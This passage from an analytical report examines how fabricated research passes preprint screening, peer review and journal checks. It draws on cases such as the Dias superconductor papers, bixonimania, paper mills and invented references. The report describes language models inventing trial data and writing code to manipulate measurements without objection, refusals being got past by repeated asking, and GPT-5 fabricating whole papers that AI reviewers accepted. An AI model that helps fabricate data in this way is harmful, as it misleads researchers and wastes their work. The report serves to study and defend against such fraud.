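arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, according to Singh, and passed 30,000 in a month for the first time in March 2026, as Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Ginsparg's figures show that the rejection rate, once low and stable, has climbed sharply since 2023. By July 2026 the number of papers that arXiv held back for a closer look was growing even faster than the rejection rate, CERN Courier (2026) reported. Smaller servers have the same problem. engrXiv (2025), which covers engineering, began declining about half of its submissions after an influx of papers that sounded technical but fell apart on inspection.

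Screening a paper takes little money or time. According to Science (2026), arXiv costs about $6.7 million a year to run and expected more than 300,000 preprints in 2026, which comes to a little over $20 each. Each preprint also takes a few minutes of a volunteer's time. A distractor would therefore have to submit many thousands of papers to waste much effort at this stage. arXiv also limits each author to two new submissions a month, so submitting 1,000 papers a month would require at least 500 authors.

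On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said many of the reviews it had been receiving were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as quoted by 404 Media. The Decoder pointed out that the rule was not formally new, because arXiv had only ever accepted such papers at its moderators' discretion.

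*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested whether reviews were the main source of AI-generated papers, running two detectors of machine-written text mostly on titles and abstracts. One detector classified 43.3% of computer science reviews and position papers from 2025 as AI-generated, compared with 23.3% of other papers. But there are far more of the other papers, so the ones it flagged outnumbered the flagged reviews and position papers by almost six to one. These figures don't measure fabrication, since an honest author can use AI to write the abstract of a real study. The rule on reviews and position papers hardly hinders a distractor, because it doesn't cover ordinary research papers, where new experimental results appear.

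The change of 21 January 2026 is a bigger obstacle to outsiders, because first-time authors now need an established arXiv author in their field to endorse them. Before then, a newcomer could usually post with only an email address from a university or research institute (Jones, 2026). Ginsparg had already seen a chatbot recommend this route to an imaginary amateur with a new theory of the universe. An anonymous person or an AI system would now have to persuade a specialist to vouch for them, or post through somebody who already has an account in good standing. Established scientists are unaffected, and Schön, for example, would have had no trouble finding an endorser.

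In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, which 404 Media quoted, included references to papers that do not exist and a chatbot's note telling the author to replace illustrative data with real numbers. One offence is enough, but a section chair has to confirm it and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would have to get their papers peer reviewed and accepted before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier, in which arXiv imposes this condition in some cases and typically lifts it after three papers.

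Preprint servers have plenty of carelessness to punish. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that about 147,000 made-up references appeared in papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and two other repositories in 2025. Software can look up a reference in seconds, but it can't check a table of measurements the same way because no comparable register of experiments exists. A ban also does little to deter someone who submits under an invented name. Sigurðsson said that outsiders had several times posted papers under the name of a large scientific collaboration without telling it, so arXiv cannot always be sure who is responsible for a submission. He also expects any detection tool to be useful only briefly, because AI systems improve and authors adapt.

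### The materials study that nobody could repeat

The best-known recent failure on arXiv is *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He released it in November 2024 and posted it on arXiv the next month. It described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company had supposedly given an AI tool for inventing materials to 1,018 of its scientists, in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings rose by 39%. The best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

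Economists had been arguing about whether AI would speed up research, and the paper offered an answer from what looked like a large randomised trial. Two of MIT's most respected economists praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Toner-Rodgers submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal.

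In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research contacted Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the tool and the laboratory. They could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which held a confidential review. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv and the journal to withdraw the paper, and arXiv did so within days. MIT said that Toner-Rodgers had left the university but did not publish its findings, citing student privacy. It has not said publicly that he invented the data.

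The first private doubt came about two months after release, but the public heard nothing for six months. Outsiders could not have settled the matter by replication, which would have required another company with a thousand materials scientists and a willingness to hand out a new tool by lottery. They could not reanalyze the data either, because the data were confidential and the company was anonymous. Economists who study firms often work under confidentiality agreements, so the secrecy did not look suspicious. They could judge the statistics, but someone with a different background had to ask whether the laboratory was plausible.

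None of arXiv's later rules would obviously have kept the paper out, because it was original research by an MIT student who could easily have found an endorser. But it probably diverted little experimental work, since nobody could test it. People who cited it, taught it or planned their own studies around it lost time, and nobody has counted them.

### An eye condition that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how false information gets from the internet into language models. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screen light. They wrote two blog posts about it and put two papers on Preprints.org, a server that the publisher MDPI supports. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, went online two days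 after submission.

Anybody who read the papers would have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name means "the lying loser", as the researcher who invented the disease told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The methods section of *Bixonimania* reports the recruitment of "fifty made-up individuals", and the stated funder was a Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The science was also absurd. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and the patients had skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

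Chatbots described bixonimania as a real condition almost at once. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest allergies and other common causes, then suggest bixonimania after ruling those out. The earliest answers may have come from the blog posts, which were already online when the first preprint was posted in late April.

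A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, after a reporter from *Nature* asked about it. The retraction notice, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, mentions "one reference to a fictitious disease". Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* published the story.

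The experiment is strong evidence that whoever screened the papers at Preprints.org did not read them closely. It is weaker evidence about other servers, since Osmanovic Thunström did not try arXiv or medRxiv. It is also evidence of how a false claim spreads, but it doesn't measure how much work the claim diverts. Nobody is known to have run a study to test bixonimania, and the condition was too minor for many people to want to run one.

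### Fabricated papers in open search engines

Many readers find papers through Google Scholar, which lists preprints, student essays and journal articles side by side. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* reports 227 papers found by searching for two stock phrases that ChatGPT used to produce, including "as of my last knowledge update". In 139 of them, the authors appeared to have used a chatbot deceptively or without disclosing it. "Fabricated" refers to the text, so the papers may not all contain invented data.

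Few of the papers came from preprint servers. Journals had published 108 of the 139, including 19 in journals that the main citation databases cover. Of the rest, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers, mostly from preprint servers. The 20 papers on health appeared at 46 web addresses, so a retraction by the original publisher would leave many copies in place. The search could find only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases, so its count doesn't measure how common papers with chatbot-written text are.

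Some repositories check even less than Preprints.org. Anyone with a free account can upload a file to Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier used for scholarly articles. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw found 1,655 records there under names that language models tend to invent, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The records were attributed to journals that do not exist, and many had false publication dates. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index papers by such authors without checking them.

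This matters more now that researchers use AI tools to search the literature. Tay tested 100 references from two specialised search tools and found that none was invented, because the tools cite only papers they have retrieved from an index. But if an index such as Semantic Scholar lists a fabricated paper, a tool that relies on it can cite the paper correctly and still mislead the user. This could help a distractor who wanted a dull falsehood to go unnoticed, since no human reader would need to recommend the false paper.

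### Faster criticism and faster spread

Defenders of preprints argue that open posting exposes errors sooner, because thousands of specialists, rather than two or three reviewers, can read a claim on its first day. LK-99 is good evidence of this, because other laboratories had explained the material within four weeks. Singh similarly argues that arXiv works because its users challenge one another and debunk weak findings. A ban on preprints would not keep false results out of the literature either, since *The Lancet* published the Surgisphere study and *Nature* published the STAP papers.

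With preprints, people can act on a claim before anybody has criticised it. In November 2020 the server Research Square posted an Egyptian trial in which ivermectin, a drug against parasites, appeared to greatly reduce deaths from Covid-19. Other researchers added the trial to their pooled analyses, which made the drug look more effective. The following July, Jack Lawrence, a student in London, reported copied text and patient records that seemed to be duplicates, and the server withdrew the preprint. Lawrence could examine the records because the authors had put their data in an online repository, which Toner-Rodgers had not done.

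How quickly critics expose a bad preprint seems to depend mostly on whether they can test its claims and have a reason to bother. When a claim is striking and many laboratories can check it, open posting probably reduces the time each team wastes. But it also lets far more teams start at once, including on claims that a journal would have rejected, so the total effort diverted could rise or fall. A minor result, or one that rests on confidential data, may spread faster without being criticized any sooner.

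## What do journals and conferences catch?

Journals and conferences examine a paper more closely than a preprint server does, but most of the fabrications they catch are careless. Reviewers read the manuscript, its figures and perhaps some supplementary files, but seldom see the raw data. Editors have added checks for copied text, reused images, impossible statistics and invented references. Each check detects only one kind of fault, so a fabricator who avoids these faults has a good chance of passing.

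### What editors add to peer review

Plagiarism software compares a manuscript with published text. It can catch a paper mill that recycles old articles, but it can't detect invented numbers in newly written prose. Nobody seems to have measured how many fabricated results it stops.

Image screening finds pictures that an author has copied, rotated or altered, like the western blots in the amyloid-beta *56 paper. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported that 3.8% of 20,621 biomedical papers contained suspicious duplicated images, and at least half of these looked deliberate. The rate was 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which had screened images before publication since 2002. Screening probably explains much of that difference, although the journal may attract more careful authors. Other journals are still retracting papers with manipulated images. Eliezer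 Masliah, a former director of neuroscience at the US National Institute on Aging, had 32 retractions by November 2026, 15 of them issued that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026).

Data-sharing rules could expose more, but many journals accept a promise to share data on request. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 papers that made this promise, and reported in 2022 that 93% of the authors declined or did not reply. Editors have more power before publication. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, the editor of *Molecular Brain*, asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts he had handled since 2017. The authors withdrew 21, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were incomplete. He suspected that in some cases the data had never existed.

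Statistical checks can detect averages that are arithmetically impossible and groups of patients that are too alike to be real. John Carlisle, the anaesthetist who had analysed Yoshitaka Fujii's trials, examined more than 500 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that 14% contained false data and called 8% "zombie trials" because they were so badly flawed, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. He found false data far more often when he had a spreadsheet of individual patients (67 of 153 trials, or 44%) than when he had only summary figures (6 of 373, or 2%).

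The journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for spreadsheets, so the trials with and without them may have differed. But even if false data were only a quarter as common in the trials without spreadsheets, Carlisle would have missed about 35 cases there. Ordinary reviewers nearly always work from summary figures, and few have his experience. Carlisle often spotted false data in the spreadsheets by finding copied blocks of patients.

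In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan of a study before anyone collects data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. That gap mostly reflects selective publication and flexible analysis, not fraud. An author who needs a publication has less reason to invent a positive result when the journal will also publish a negative one. The format does not stop a distractor, who can submit a sensible plan, wait a few months and then make up the data.

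### Two superconductors in *Nature*

In October 2020, *Nature* published a paper by Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester, Ashkan Salamat of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and colleagues. They reported that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen was a superconductor at 15 °C, though only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, saw suspiciously smooth graphs and unexplained steps in the analysis, according to Undark's *A potential triumph in physics, dogged by accusation and doubt* (2023). He asked for the raw data, but the team refused for more than a year, saying it was seeking patents.

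Hirsch needed the raw data because the published graphs showed the measurements only after the team had subtracted a background signal, the part of a reading that comes from the apparatus and not from the sample. When the team finally released data for one graph, critics argued that somebody had calculated the supposed raw numbers from the published curve. Smithsonian Magazine's *This breakthrough could make longer-lasting batteries and better power grids* describes their case. Hirsch told Chemistry World that "we would never have known" if Dias had not released the data.

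*Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 because the team had used a non-standard method to subtract the background. All nine authors objected (Banks 2023, *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions*). Rochester held three inquiries and said it had found no evidence of misconduct. According to Inside Higher Ed, it did not interview Dias's graduate students for those inquiries, though they had repeatedly raised concerns about the work.

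Less than six months after that retraction, on 8 March 2023, *Nature* published a second claim from Dias and Salamat, that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and a little nitrogen was a superconductor at 21 °C and only 10,000 atmospheres. Most of the referees for the two papers gave ambiguous support at best for publication, according to *Ars Technica*'s report *Superconductivity researcher found to have committed misconduct* (2024). A physicist's blog at the University of Göttingen (2024) reports that only one of the second paper's four referees thought it contained solid proof of superconductivity. The blog also quotes Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, as saying that editors should judge the science and "not who the authors are".

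Another *Nature* editor, Karl Ziemelis, said that revisions had largely resolved the referees' questions. He added, in Scientific American's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature Superconductor Study*, that peer review cannot detect "whether the paper as written accurately reflects the research as it was undertaken". Dias maintained that he had shared all the data with the referees. If he did, they still had no way to tell where the data had come from. David Ceperley, a physicist who wrote a commentary on the result for *Nature*, told Banks that he had received only the accepted manuscript, without data files or referees' comments.

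Many specialists distrusted the second paper immediately, partly because the team had again subtracted a background. Several laboratories made their own samples and found no superconductivity. A group led by Russell Hemley in Chicago reported partial confirmation, but its samples came from Dias's laboratory. Dias's team had also acknowledged in the paper that only about 35% of samples worked, which gave the paper's defenders an explanation for other laboratories' failures.

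The replications did not settle the matter. An anonymous critic's analysis of the data prompted *Nature* to investigate, and eight of the eleven authors, including Salamat, asked for a retraction, saying that the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing. *Nature* retracted it on 7 November 2023, eight months after publication, whereas the first paper was retracted after 23 months.

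Another journal, *Physical Review Letters*, had meanwhile sent a 2021 paper by the same team to four outside experts. Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct* reports that all four found the data Salamat supplied did not match the published figures. The journal retracted that paper in August 2023. In June 2024 it retracted another after repeatedly trying to locate the raw data, which was Dias's fifth retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024).

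Rochester's fourth investigation used outside scientists and did interview the students. It took ten months to examine 16 allegations and concluded in February 2024 that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, according to The Hindu. Dias has denied misconduct. By November 2024 the university no longer employed him.

The referees were right to doubt the second paper, but they could only advise the editors, who made the decision. Judging the work and not its author protects unknown scientists from prejudice. Here it also protected a team whose previous paper the same journal had just retracted, and it would protect an anonymous fabricator too. However, a stranger could not have supplied samples and would not have had a university announcing that it had found no misconduct. A stranger would also have had no co-authors who could ask for a retraction.

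### Paper mills

*Nature*'s editors gave the Dias papers a great deal of attention, but paper mills submit to hundreds of less prominent journals, where most papers get much less. In August 2025, Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University reported in *PNAS* that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with about 15 years for the whole scientific literature. Retractions were doubling only every 3.3 years, so journals are clearly falling behind. If those rates held for a decade, which they probably won't, suspect papers would multiply about a hundredfold and retractions about eightfold.

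Some editors contribute to the problem. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* who handled only 1.3% of its articles but 30% of those it later retracted. Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* reports that paper mills may also invent reviewers, bribe editors or place their own people on editorial boards. It also describes an analysis of 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers, in which 2% to 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal.

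Reviewers at one pharmacology journal do not seem to have found fake papers particularly suspicious. *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* took an average of 126 days to publish papers it later retracted as fakes, and 130 days for comparable genuine ones. The fakes then went unrecognised for one to six years, according to *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology*.

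Screening the published literature gives a rough idea of how many such papers get through. The tool that flagged 250,000 cancer papers reads only titles and abstracts, and looks for wording that resembles retracted paper-mill articles. Its developers reported in the *BMJ* in January 2026 that it had flagged nearly 10% of the 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The annual share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In tests on papers of known status, the tool was right 91% of the time, but if it wrongly flagged even 4% of genuine papers, nearly 100,000 of the flags would be mistakes. Paper mills could also evade it by changing their writing style.

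Journals can retract papers in bulk once they recognise the problem. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reports that the publisher Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 articles, and that the journal *Bioengineered* retracted another 119 in November 2026 as part of a continuing investigation. The success of paper mills is good evidence that formulaic false papers can enter journals in large numbers. It is weak evidence that such papers would divert much laboratory work, because paper mills do not want anyone to test their papers.

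### References that do not exist

Until recently, few journals checked whether the references in a paper existed. In *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an automated audit of nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published since the start of 2023. They used software to look up each reference in PubMed, then search three other databases, including Google Scholar, before classing it as fabricated. The table uses figures from CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

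| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, and the number of fabricated references per paper rose about fourteenfold. Fabricated references were still very rare. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000, spread over 2,810 papers.

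Most of these papers probably describe real research. About 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that many were likely honest mistakes by people who had not checked an AI tool's output. Others look worse, such as a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references were false, and each false one credited a real urologist with a plausible article on the paper's narrow subject. In 2025, two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 invented references on unrelated topics such as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues consider that pattern consistent with a paper mill.

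Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. The count dates from the audit itself, so many publishers may not have known about the problem, and the figure is better evidence that they failed to notice it than that they refused to act. About 9% of the references called fabricated may be real, and according to Practical Neurology, nobody measured how many fabricated references the audit missed.

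Journals are starting to check submissions for fake references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Alison Johnston, co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them. The publisher Frontiers flags around 5% of manuscripts for possible reference problems, though some turn out to be fine. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference-checking tool, said the tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. That suggests publishers already stop most of them, but a rejected author can fix the references and submit to another journal.

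People still have to check the tools' results. *Nature*'s reporters and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and the reporters examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, cleared 22 and could not decide about the other 13. A paper that reports a fabricated experiment can also have entirely real references. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern, thinks that real references cited inaccurately or selectively are a bigger problem and much harder to detect.

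### Thirty-eight months for a decision

When readers report a suspect paper, the journal usually takes years to decide what to do. The best figures come from a group led from Monash University in Australia, which wrote to publishers about 891 papers, mostly on women's health, between November 2017 and April 2024. By the end of that period, publishers had decided on 263 of them: they retracted 152, attached a formal warning called an expression of concern to 75, corrected 6 and cleared 30. Only 13% of cases reached a decision within a year, and the median time to a decision was 38 months.

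A median may seem odd when more than two-thirds of the cases were still open. The group used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the share of cases still undecided after *t* months as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

where nᵢ is the number of cases still open and under observation at the start of month *i*, and dᵢ is the number decided during that month. The median is the month in which S falls to one half. A complaint sent in 2023 counts for as long as the group had followed it and then drops out, so recent complaints do not make publishers look either faster or slower than they are. But only complaints sent by early 2021 could have been open for 38 months, and these were less than a third of the total. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how publishers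 treated the oldest cases.

The 38 months also run from the complaint, not from publication, so they cover only the last part of a paper's correction lag. Publishers varied widely. Karger took a median of seven months for nine papers, while Elsevier took 42 months for 204. The group had picked papers that looked untrustworthy, and three-quarters of them came from Egypt, so the results may not apply to other fields. The group seems to have raised few false alarms, since 86% of the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern.

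Journals can be slow to act even after a formal investigation. The University of Maryland finished investigating the biologist Richard Eckert in January 2020, and in August 2024 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had faked data in 13 published papers. The university had written to the journals and later followed up with some of them. According to Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024), journals had still not acted on 10 of 17 suspect papers.

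The Monash group blames the rules as well as the publishers. COPE's guidelines set no deadlines and recommend that the author's own institution investigate, although it has a reputation to protect. In 2023, a British parliamentary committee proposed a two-month limit. Delay does the most damage in medicine, where researchers pool trials to decide how doctors should treat patients. For example, guidelines on a device for Caesarean sections changed only once a journal had retracted the dominant trial, five years after somebody first raised concerns.

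### More papers than reviewers can read

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where thousands of papers arrive by a single deadline and volunteers have a few weeks to review them. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, received about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and more than 30,000 in 2025, according to Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of researchers do more than 90% of the reviewing. At four three-hour reviews per submission, reviewing 30,000 submissions takes 360,000 hours, or roughly 200 person-years. A thousand extra papers would add nearly seven person-years.

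A flood could also weaken the reviewers' judgement of everything else. NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% of submissions between 2021 and 2025, and the rate hardly changed from year to year. Shan and colleagues work out what happens if a conference holds its rate steady while junk arrives. Let *a* be the acceptance rate, H the number of genuine papers and J the number of junk papers, all of which the conference rejects. Then

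share of genuine papers accepted = a × (1 + J/H)

If a conference accepts 25% of submissions and receives 10,000 genuine papers and 2,000 junk ones, it accepts 3,000 papers, all of them genuine. The share of genuine papers accepted rises from 25% to 30%, so weaker work gets in. A well-made fabrication that reviewers had mistaken for a genuine borderline paper would also have a better chance. Shan and colleagues describe a potential threat in which somebody submits junk papers on purpose to help their own papers get in. A conference could remove this threat by letting its acceptance rate fall.

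Quick automatic checks can do some of the work of peer review. The machine-learning conference ICLR had the company GPTZero screen more than 700,000 references for its 2026 meeting. The software flagged 9,000 for people to check, and Naddaf and Quill report that these appeared in around 1,000 manuscripts. Checking them at five minutes each would take 750 hours, while reviewing 1,000 papers in full would take about 12,000 hours. The organisers rejected any paper in which they confirmed an invented reference.

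## What can AI systems fabricate, and who can tell?

Many checks at journals and conferences work because human fabricators cut corners, such as by copying images, reusing graphs or duplicating blocks of patient data. An AI system can generate new text, numbers and images every time, so it need not leave those traces. In some blinded tests, experts could not tell AI-made images from real ones. AI reviewers have also accepted most of a batch of papers for which no experiments had been run. The leading models refuse many requests to fabricate, but someone who keeps asking or switches to another model can often get help.

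### Text and references

In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Catherine Gao and colleagues (2023) gave reviewers a mix of genuine medical abstracts and ones that an early version of ChatGPT had written around invented results. The reviewers recognised 68% of the invented abstracts and wrongly suspected 14% of the genuine ones. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so reviewers would probably do worse today.

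Readers can still identify some AI-written text by looking up its references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 AI-invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Two-thirds of the citations were complete inventions, and most of the rest had some details wrong. Nearly all the papers contained only one or two of these citations, as in the audit of biomedical papers, so the findings are better evidence that reviewers rarely check references than that authors committed fraud.

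AI-written text can have other faults. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) cites an examination of 50 AI-generated research documents, 24% of which borrowed substantially from existing work without acknowledgement. The researchers who found invented authors on Zenodo told Maiberg that each model favours certain names so consistently that a name can help identify the model. Elena Vasquez, for example, was especially common in text from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers doubted that names would remain useful clues for long, because newer models are trained on an internet full of these invented names. A distractor who read the manuscript before posting it could remove most of these signs.

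### Invented measurements

In 2023, three Italian eye specialists had GPT-4 invent the data for a clinical trial. The data made one kind of corneal transplant look better than another, although a real trial had found similar results for both. Statisticians who examined the dataset for *Nature* noticed that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. A current model could probably avoid both faults. It would also not need to copy blocks of patients, a sign John Carlisle often used to detect false trials.

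AI can also help alter real measurements. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials research, reports that language models such as Google's Gemini wrote code on request to manipulate diffraction data, which reveal a material's crystal structure, and to smooth the results of long battery tests. The models did so within minutes and raised no ethical objection.

The evidence for a suspected case in chemistry is weaker. In November 2026 the science blogger Leonid Schneider reported that a pseudonymous critic, Dayo Maor, had found signs that chemists were using AI to invent spectra, the charts that identify a compound by how it absorbs or emits radiation. Forgers used to assemble these charts by hand from pieces of real ones. In *How AI will end science fraud*, Schneider (2026) argues that AI tools can now produce flawless data from nothing. This is an allegation on a blog,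 and it gives little indication of how common the practice is.

Schneider thinks that AI can invent even raw data. The materials scientists whom Chemistry World interviewed about fake microscope images were more hopeful, and wanted journals to require the original instrument files, which are much harder to fake than a picture in a PDF. Both could be right, since these files could be harder to forge but still possible. AI cannot fabricate a working physical sample, so someone who falsely claims to have made a superconductor will soon have to explain why other laboratories may not test it.

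### Pictures that experts could not sort

Experts were mistaking synthetic microscope images for real ones well before ChatGPT. In 2020, the developers of *nucleAIzer*, a program that finds cell nuclei in images, asked pathologists and biologists to pick out the synthetic images from a set that was half real. The experts were correct about 57% of the time. The developers wanted realistic images to train their software and were not studying fraud.

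Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, ran a much larger test, showing 816 students eight genuine images of mouse kidney tissue and eight made by an AI image generator. Students who had studied tissue samples before classified 69.3% of the images correctly, and the others 54.5%. Only ten of the 526 experienced students got every image right. Even when the generator had learned from only 15 real images, students mistook its images for genuine slightly more often than they mistook genuine images for AI-generated ones.

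Experts did worse in the most recent tests. Davydiuk, Krieg and colleagues (2025), in *The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science*, showed 250 scientists pairs of microscope images, one real and one made with ChatGPT. According to *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, experts were right between 40% and 51% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used an OpenAI image tool released in 2026 to alter 52 published images of western blots and of tumours from mice so that each appeared to show a different result. They tested 24 researchers with doctorates and at least five years' experience, who judged 50.5% of the images correctly.

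Kamitani and Shirakawa's likelihood ratio can be used to compare these tests. A ratio of 1 means that people are as likely to accept a fake as a genuine item.

| What people judged | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts, 2023 | 86% | 32% | 2.7 |
| Kidney tissue, experienced students, 2024 | 69% | 31% | 2.3 |
| Kidney tissue, other students, 2024 | 54% | 45% | 1.2 |
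| Western blots and tumours, researchers, 2026 | 61.5% | 61.5% | 1.0 |

Even a ratio of 2.3 is too low to help an editor much. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 submitted images are fake and that reviewers judge them as well as the experienced students did. They would flag about 28 of the fakes and nearly 300 genuine images, so only about one in twelve flagged images would be fake. An editor could not reasonably investigate every author whose image was flagged.

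The tests differed in too many ways for the falling ratios to prove that experts are becoming less able to spot fakes. Luo and colleagues altered real images, which left much of each picture authentic. They also made an average of five to ten attempts at each image and discarded the failures. Their result therefore applies to forgeries selected for being convincing, though a real forger would presumably select them the same way. The students in the kidney test were mostly undergraduates, and an experienced pathologist might have done better. But participants in such tests know that some of the images are fake, while ordinary reviewers seldom look for fakes. Commercial detection software did somewhat better than the researchers in the 2026 test, but not well enough for journals to rely on.

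Careless forgers still get caught. In December 2025 the *Journal of Translational Medicine* published a study of microplastics and a cancer of the nose and throat. 凤凰网's *顶刊论文中的实验图片被质疑用AI生成，湖南省科技厅同步核查学术不端* (2026) reports that eleven months later Chinese readers noticed two errors. A ruler in the tumour photographs had twelve divisions to the centimetre instead of ten, and the authors' address gave their province as "Human" instead of Hunan. Readers suspected that AI had made the pictures, and the provincial science department ordered the authors' hospital to investigate. Nobody has yet established how the images were made. If the readers are right, the reviewers and editors missed AI-generated images that they could have caught by counting the marks on the ruler.

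### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of complete fabricated papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote machine learning papers without running any experiments, inventing the results and graphs it needed. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper, and the average of their overall scores determined whether it was accepted.

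To find out what score should count as acceptance, Jiang and colleagues had the same three models review 200 real submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference. They chose two thresholds:

- The strict threshold was an average of 7, which came closest to reproducing the conference's own acceptance rate of about 32%.
- The lenient threshold was an average of 6.67, at which they estimated that a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

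GPT-5 wrote six kinds of paper, which differed in how they tried to impress reviewers. Reviewers most often accepted those that claimed spectacular improvements, passing 67% at the strict threshold and 82% at the lenient one. The strict threshold was a total of 21 across three scores and the lenient one was 20, so a single point decided the outcome for about 15% of these papers. The least successful kind passed the strict threshold 32% of the time, about as often as real submissions. Papers that combined every approach passed 52% of the time and aroused the most suspicion.

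At least one of the three AI reviewers raised a concern about integrity in 40% of the papers with spectacular claims and 52% of those that combined every approach. But a concern did not reliably lower the score. The model that raised the most concerns, o3, gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the kind of paper. For o4-mini the share was between 50% and 100%, but these percentages are based on only a few papers.

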